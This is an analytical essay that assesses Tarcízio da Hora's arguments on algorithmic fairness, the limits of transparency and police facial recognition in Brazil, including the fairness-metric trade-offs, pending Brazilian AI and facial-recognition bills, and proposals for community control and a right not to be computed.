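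The news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, of racial bias because its error rates differed by race. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), Alexandra Chouldechova showed that such differences follow directly when a tool whose scores are free of predictive bias is used on groups with different rates of reoffending. She added that the tool could still do unequal harm if courts punish high scorers more severely. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) explains that a tool can combine equal error rates with scores free of predictive bias only if the groups have equal rates of true cases or the tool separates true cases from the rest perfectly. Demographic parity, another measure da Hora names, requires similar results across whole groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that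 when the rates of true cases differ, equal average scores are incompatible with calibration, which means that a given score carries the same risk in each group.

Da Hora concludes that someone has to choose between these measures and that the choice is political, even when engineers hide it in a parameter. That conclusion follows, but it does not make prediction illegitimate, because the same formula applies to a human judge who sorts people into risky and safe. Nor does every conflict between measures reveal an injustice. The philosophical paper *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal false positive rates are not a good measure of fairness. If so, losing them may matter little.

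Her best response would combine this argument with the one about labels. The 50 and 20 percent in the example are meant to be true rates, but courts observe new arrests, not new crimes. If police watch group A more closely, part of the difference in rates that makes the measures conflict comes from policing.

### Transparency as a defence

Da Hora is also sceptical of demands to make algorithms transparent. Suppose a bank discloses that its model relies heavily on postcodes, and proves that they predict default. She asks whether this makes the system fairer or only easier to defend. The bank's explanation leaves out how the city became segregated, and why anyone should accept that an address determines who gets credit.

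Her view runs against much of the literature. Simões-Gomes, Roberto and Mendonça (2020), in *Viés algorítmico*, reviewed 123 articles on algorithmic bias and found transparency in 53 of them, more than any other normative theme counted. Most of those 53 articles favour transparency, often with reservations. But the review describes two empirical studies in which the researchers argued that more transparency would not have fixed the bias they had found. This supports da Hora's claim that transparency is not enough. Her further claim, that transparency can help an institution defend exclusion, is plausible for the bank but untested.

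It also seems to conflict with her complaint that Brazilian police do not disclose how they use facial recognition. The two positions are compatible if we distinguish between two kinds of transparency. An explanation of how software computed a score may well serve as a defence. Data on where cameras are, how many faces they scan and how many stops go wrong are more likely to embarrass the police. Without such data, nobody could discover the 800 and 200 wrong alerts in the earlier example.

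### Where the technical analogies fail

Some of the essay's other arguments treat features of the mathematics as if they were political positions, and they are its weakest part.

Da Hora stresses that Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher developed basic statistical tools while promoting eugenics. The history is sound, but she credits Simões-Gomes and colleagues with tracing these connections, and their review mentions neither Galton nor eugenics. The 2026 paper cites a proper history, Donald MacKenzie's *Statistics in Britain*. But a method's origins do not condemn it. Economists, for example, use Galton's regression to measure racial pay gaps. Da Hora replies that the heritage survives in current habits, such as sorting people and treating distance from the average as a defect. That claim needs evidence from current practice. Her police data example provides some, but the vocabulary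 she points to, including "outliers" and "fitness functions", does not.

She also objects that computers process people in batches, as interchangeable units. Batching is a way to use hardware efficiently, and a trained model that scores 64 applicants together normally gives each person the same score they would have received alone. Her underlying complaint is that the model applies one rule to everybody and gives no one a chance to tell their story. She is right, but the same is true of a paper form, and a uniform rule can protect people from an official's whims.

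Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a model's numbers in small steps that reduce its error. Da Hora contrasts this with racial justice, which she says often needs sudden leaps. But the size of these steps is unrelated to the pace of social change. If a legislature rewrote the rules for public benefits overnight, developers could use gradient descent to fit a model to the new rules the next day.

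Da Hora argues that machine learning works well on cases that resemble its training data, and that it can only reproduce and refine what already exists. This is too broad as a general claim, since AI systems found new constructions in mathematics in 2026, but it may still hold for models that predict people's lives from past records. A system working on mathematics can try something new and check whether the proof works. A model that scores a student from a poor district can't check its score this way, and if few people from there have had the chance to attend university, its records contain few examples of how they would do.

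### Whether the code can be rewritten

In the same essay, da Hora writes that the problem lies in "the very conception of the project" and that code, like any text, can be rewritten. These claims seem to conflict, because rewriting code seems able to fix only a flaw in implementation, not one in the project itself.

The two statements are compatible if "the project" means using predictions to decide people's life chances, rather than computing in general. Da Hora supports this reading when she says that she does not want to destroy computation and that the problem lies in machine learning as applied in structurally unequal societies. On this reading, engineers could write programs for other purposes, but no patch would make a program just if its purpose is to rank people by their expected future. In *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, da Hora narrows her criticism further, to operations that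 turn living people into "governable proxies" without mechanisms of accountability.

That last condition leaves unclear whether the operation is wrong because it lacks accountability or because converting a person into data is wrong in itself. In the first case, a system with real rights of appeal might be acceptable, and reform has a purpose. In the second, no right of appeal could help, but the objection then applies to much more than police cameras. Da Hora criticises the sorting of Brazilians into categories such as *branco*, *pardo* and *preto* as a tool of colonial hierarchy, but her main figure on arrests, the 90.5 percent, exists only because researchers sorted people into those categories and counted them.

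## Bans, regulation and who should govern AI

Some of da Hora's warnings about facial recognition would apply even if it never misidentified anyone. In *Surveillance Algorithms*, she says police could use it for mass surveillance of opponents, journalists and social movements. She thinks the danger is greater in Brazil because of the state's long history of authoritarian surveillance, from the military dictatorship to recent operations at protests.

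A watchlist of people with arrest warrants would be of little use for identifying demonstrators, because an accurate system ignores anyone who isn't on the list. Police would have to add other photographs, such as those from driving licences, or keep the footage and search it later. Neither step would require new cameras or be visible to the crowd. The database for Rio's 2019 pilot included data from the state's motor vehicle department as well as lists of wanted and missing people, according to *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil* (2024), a chapter in an academic collection. The pilot also recovered vehicles, so the department's data may have been used only to find stolen cars.

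A Ministry of Justice dossier on "anti-fascists", which the Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional, is a recent precedent for political misuse. Moreira (2022) cites it in *Miniguia para juristas sobre o uso de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial*, a guide for lawyers. Nothing suggests that the ministry used facial recognition to compile the dossier, but it supports da Hora's view that political surveillance did not end with the dictatorship.

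The deterrent effect on protest is harder to establish. In a 2021 mini-documentary, Joy Buolamwini told da Hora and the researcher Mariah Rafaela Silva that some people will stay at home if they know police will scan a demonstration, no matter how accurate the software is. This is plausible, but neither she nor da Hora gives a measurement, and people who stay at home are easy to overlook.

Cameras may also keep people away from public services. Cameras in a public health unit identified a pregnant woman, and press reports say her aggressive arrest brought on a premature birth. The case appears in the introduction to the Portuguese edition of *De Olho nos Vigilantes*, a report by INCLO, an international network of civil liberties organisations. The introduction describes other cases as misidentifications, but not hers. If the match was correct, more accurate software would not have prevented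 her arrest, and other people with warrants now have a reason to avoid clinics.

### Correcting the system or stopping it

In *The Problem of Automated Facial Recognition Technologies in Brazil*, Souza and Zanatta (2021) distinguish two arguments against the technology. The argument from bias is that it makes too many mistakes, especially about Black people, so its users should correct it or pause its use until they can. The argument from oppression is that even a perfect system would erode civil liberties and the presumption of innocence, so police should stop using it. Souza and Zanatta take the second argument from the philosopher Evan Selinger and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, who compare facial recognition to landmines, which many countries agreed to ban outright.

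In 2021 Souza and Zanatta found that Brazilian organisations relied mainly on the argument that facial recognition is biased, but saw signs of a move towards the argument that it would do harm even if it worked equally well for everyone. Da Hora has gradually moved the same way. In her 2021 thesis she used error rates and arrests as her main evidence of harm, but in the chapters on slavery she already treated surveillance as a means of control. By 2026 she was making the second argument, though she still argues from bias too, and she uses both arguments in *Surveillance Algorithms*.

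Da Hora's objection to turning a face into numbers fits neither category. A judge could accept that scanning a protest violates freedom of assembly without having a view on whether turning a face into numbers does violence to it. Her objection would also apply to unlocking a phone with face recognition, which makes the same conversion.

### A ban and a set of rules

Da Hora belongs to Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira (roughly, "Get My Face Out of Your Sights"), a campaign for a total ban on facial recognition in public security. The campaign does not ask for a ban on using it to unlock phones. Moreira, who wrote the campaign's guide for lawyers, argues that the technology is costly and ineffective, violates rights and does not address the causes of violence. She would rather the state treated education, health, housing and child protection as part of security policy.

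Da Hora's evidence is uneven. During a 2019 operation at Rio's Maracanã stadium, seven of the 11 people detained through facial recognition had been misidentified. That is direct evidence of harm, although the number is small. She also reports that only 3.6 percent of 903 alerts in Bahia that year led to arrest warrants, but some of the other alerts may have been correct and officers may have failed to reach the people flagged.

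Moreira concludes that the technology "in its current state of development" is not worth the cost. Taken alone, that conclusion supports only a pause, because a vendor could answer it with a better product. The case for a permanent ban has to rest on harms that would remain even if the technology were accurate.

The scope of a ban matters too. In 2021 police in the state of Piauí arrested José Domingos Leitão, a 52-year-old bricklayer, because an identification institute in the Federal District had wrongly matched his face to a card fraudster's. He spent three days in custody. A ban on live scanning alone would probably not have protected him, because the match did not come from a street camera.

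Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups that belongs to the campaign, has been working on the general AI bill. In a submission to the Senate, the campaign and its allies proposed changes on police facial recognition and autonomous weapons (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2024). The amendment the coalition later sought is narrower than the campaign's demand. It would ban remote identification for public security only in real time and in places open to the public (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2025). The clause may not have allowed for a broader ban, but the amendment would not prevent searches like the one that led to Leitão.

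*De Olho nos Vigilantes*, the Portuguese edition of *Eyes on the Watchers*, contains 18 principles for police use of facial recognition. Experts from INCLO's member organisations, not Da Hora, drafted them in 2023 and 2024. Her institute and Conectas later translated and published the report, and she is one of the people credited with revising the translation. The two organisations added their own introduction, which says that police should not use the technology at all.

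The principles ban live facial recognition. For other searches, police would need a specific legal basis and a judge's prior authorisation, and they would have to document every search. They could not question, arrest or detain anyone based on a match alone. They would also have to consult the public and, before using a system, publish impact assessments independent of the vendor's own. Other principles require an independent oversight body, notification of misidentifications and annual reports on them.

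INCLO says these rules are minimum standards, not an endorsement of police use. They are consistent with the report's call for a ban, because someone can want police to stop using facial recognition and still want them to check a person's identity before making an arrest in the meantime. The rule on detention might have prevented Gildeane Santos's second stop in Aracaju, and the rule on live use would have prevented both.

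The greater risk is that a legislature could adopt the rules on paperwork, leave out the ban on live scanning and present the result as responsible use. Da Hora similarly thinks transparency can make an unfair system easier to defend. A campaign that wants both the rules and the ban therefore needs to treat the ban as non-negotiable.

### What the law leaves out

Brazil's 2018 general data protection law, the LGPD, classifies biometric data as sensitive, so a bank that checks a customer's face needs explicit consent or another legal ground, such as preventing fraud. But article 4 exempts data processing done only for public security, national defence, state security or criminal investigation, so the law restricts banks checking customers' faces more than police scanning crowds.

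Article 4 also requires a separate law for the exempt activities, with proportionate measures and respect for due process. According to Souza and Zanatta, a committee of jurists appointed by the president of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, drafted one. Congress has not passed it.

Some legal limits still apply, so the common criticism that the result is a legal vacuum is slightly exaggerated. *Surveillance Algorithms* says the national data protection authority, the ANPD, has no direct power over police projects. But *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil* notes that the same article requires the ANPD to issue opinions or recommendations on the exempt activities and to request impact assessments. The Constitution also applies. In 2020 the Supreme Court voted 10 to 1 to stop the federal government from obtaining telephone subscribers' data for its statistics agency, and recognised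 a fundamental right to data protection.

Someone could use that right to challenge a police system. But lawsuits usually come after the cameras are in place, and people who don't know that police have scanned them are unlikely to sue. A statute could set limits in advance.

### The bills in Congress

The Senate approved the general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, on 10 December 2024, as Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reported. The bill sorts AI systems by risk and prohibits some uses, including real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, such as that done with police street cameras. Senator Mecias de Jesus had proposed deleting this prohibition, according to an amendment report from the Senado Federal, but it stayed in the bill.

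It came with broad exceptions, however, for criminal investigations, searches for missing people, suspects caught in the act of more serious crimes, and the execution of arrest warrants. Executing warrants is already the main police use of these cameras. The public defenders and CESeC, the Rio research centre, said that in practice the text works as a broad authorisation, according to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025). Coalizão Direitos na Rede adds that the bill does not assign the exceptions a risk level or specify which governance rules apply to them. Police could therefore be allowed to use the cameras for warrants with few of the duties that the bill imposes on other risky systems.

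The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to the Senado Federal's official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). The Chamber set up a special committee the following month. It is unclear whether deputies had voted on the bill by late 2026. If deputies amend the bill, it returns to the Senate.

A second bill, PL 1828/2023, deals with facial recognition itself. The version before the Chamber in July 2026 allowed these cameras in stations, train carriages, public buildings and streets, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026). It also required transparency and data security and prohibited "mass surveillance". That term needs a definition, because if scanning everyone who walks down a street does not count as mass surveillance, it is hard to see what the prohibition would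 prevent. The bill has since passed to the Senate, where it was awaiting its next step on 1 September, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2023).

If both bills became law in these forms, courts would have to reconcile one bill's ban, which has exceptions, with the other's limited permission. Neither bill would give the campaign what it wants. *Surveillance Algorithms* also mentions an older proposal for a moratorium, PL 3495/2019, which Congress has not approved.

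State politicians show little sign of wanting a ban either. Between 2023 and 2025, legislators in five southern and south-eastern states made 183 proposals on AI. Bocchini (2026), in *Proposições legislativas sobre IA favorecem controle e vigilância*, reports on a dossier in which a racial justice group found that the proposals focused much more on control and surveillance than on subjects such as education.

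### The case for police cameras

Police have a serious argument for facial recognition. An officer cannot memorise thousands of faces, but a camera can help police find people whose arrest a court has already ordered. If a fugitive is violent, finding them may also protect others.

*Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil* gives some figures that Rio's military police published for their 2019 pilot. In the first ten days, 34 cameras in Copacabana captured 2,993,692 facial images, and the system reported 2,465 matches. The project later expanded to 95 cameras. Its totals for the whole period from March to October were 63 arrests, two missing people found and five vehicles recovered. In the state of Paraíba, cameras at Campina Grande's São João festival helped police arrest 25 people in 2022.

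Rio's police said their safeguards included encrypting the data and having operators immediately discard false matches. Both are worth having, but officers may still make an armed stop before they check who the person is.

The Rio system also produced many matches for each arrest. Even if it had reported no further matches after the first ten days, the 63 arrests would be only 2.6 percent of the matches. Operators discarded some of the other matches, so not all of them led to stops, but the published figures don't include how many people officers stopped by mistake. Without that number, nobody can weigh the arrests against the harm. The figures also don't include how many of the 63 people police would have found anyway, or how dangerous they were.

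These numbers come from early projects, and larger programmes have since led to many more arrests. São Paulo's city government displays a running count, known as the *Prisômetro* ("arrest meter"). But more arrests would not resolve the objection about protests, because a system that is good at finding fugitives would also be good at finding activists. O Panóptico, CESeC's monitoring project, also objects to the cost, calculating that Bahia's spending could have paid for 1,500 mobile intensive care ambulances. That comparison is persuasive only if the cameras do less good than the ambulances would, and the evidence on the cameras' results is missing.

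### Community control

Da Hora wants affected communities to have a say in these decisions rather than leaving them to police and vendors. In *Contra a métrica do mundo*, Da Hora (2025) calls for "community computing", in which the people a system affects control it and can hold it to account, and for data sovereignty, in which communities control data about themselves. She also argues that making algorithms transparent achieves little without a "redistribution of epistemic authority", meaning a change in who decides what counts as knowledge.

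Da Hora's argument implies that Black, Indigenous and peripheral communities should help decide whether to build a system, what counts as an error and who audits it. For example, an audit led by people from heavily policed neighbourhoods might start with wrongful stops rather than laboratory accuracy. But she does not propose a quota or an auditing body, or say how communities would choose their representatives. Her public teaching on algorithms complements this idea because people need to understand a system to govern it.

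Brazilian law already offers a modest precedent. When the Supreme Court reviewed a federal decree on sharing personal data between government departments, it rejected the make-up of the committee in charge and gave the government 60 days to open it to other democratic institutions. Da Hora is asking for control, which would include the power to refuse. A committee seat, such as her own on TikTok's safety council, gives someone a voice but not that power.

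A harder problem arises when a community approves the cameras. Residents of a violent district might vote for them, and the people most likely to be wrongly stopped might be in the minority. A street camera also scans visitors, who had no vote. Community control therefore cannot replace individual rights, and da Hora also proposes an individual right.

### The right not to be computed

In her essay, da Hora defends what she calls the right not to be computed, predicted or optimised, drawing on the American sociologist Ruha Benjamin, the Indigenous scholar Kim TallBear and Black Brazilian thought. She refuses practices including predicting people's futures from an oppressive past and automating decisions about liberty, dignity and opportunity, but says she is not rejecting computation. Taken literally, the right would be unworkable, since a hospital could not put a patient's blood test into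 a computer. The essay does not discuss facial recognition, so readers have to work out how the right applies to it.

The search for a missing child is a difficult test for a ban on facial recognition, because it could do great good with a small risk of error. If police loaded one child's photograph into cameras at a station that 100,000 people pass through each day, and the software wrongly matched one stranger in a million, it would produce about one false alert every ten days. A search against a large watchlist would produce far more.

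But it would still scan all 100,000 people. If each has an absolute right not to be computed, police cannot search for the child this way. Few parents would accept that. Da Hora replies that police use rare successes to justify a permanent system, but that does not rule out a temporary search. A more defensible version of the right would forbid scanning by default but let police search for one named child for a fixed time, provided they delete the other faces at once and switch off the matching afterwards.

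PL 1828 has some of these limits. In the July version, a search for a missing person needs a formal request from a relative or an authority, a time limit and a way to audit it. But the bill also permits cameras in streets and stations more generally, so the matching can continue after the search ends. Another bill on facial recognition for missing people, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 745, de 2022* (2022), had been waiting since March 2025 for a senator to report on it.

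Da Hora argues that people do not truly consent to facial recognition when the alternative is losing an essential service. Her argument extends to bank logins, which seem easier to justify because the customer starts the check, the software compares one face with one stored face, and a thief may be the only person it keeps out. On her view, a bank would have to offer another way in, such as a password or a visit to a branch, at no extra cost. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 3822, de 2023* (2023) deals with facial recognition or digital biometrics for opening bank accounts. A choice between a face and a fingerprint would not satisfy her, because both turn the customer's body into data.

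The same test applies to social security, where the government uses facial recognition to confirm that people receiving benefits are still alive. A pensioner who struggles to travel may well prefer a phone check to a trip to an office. For that person, the right should protect the option to use the software as well as to refuse it.
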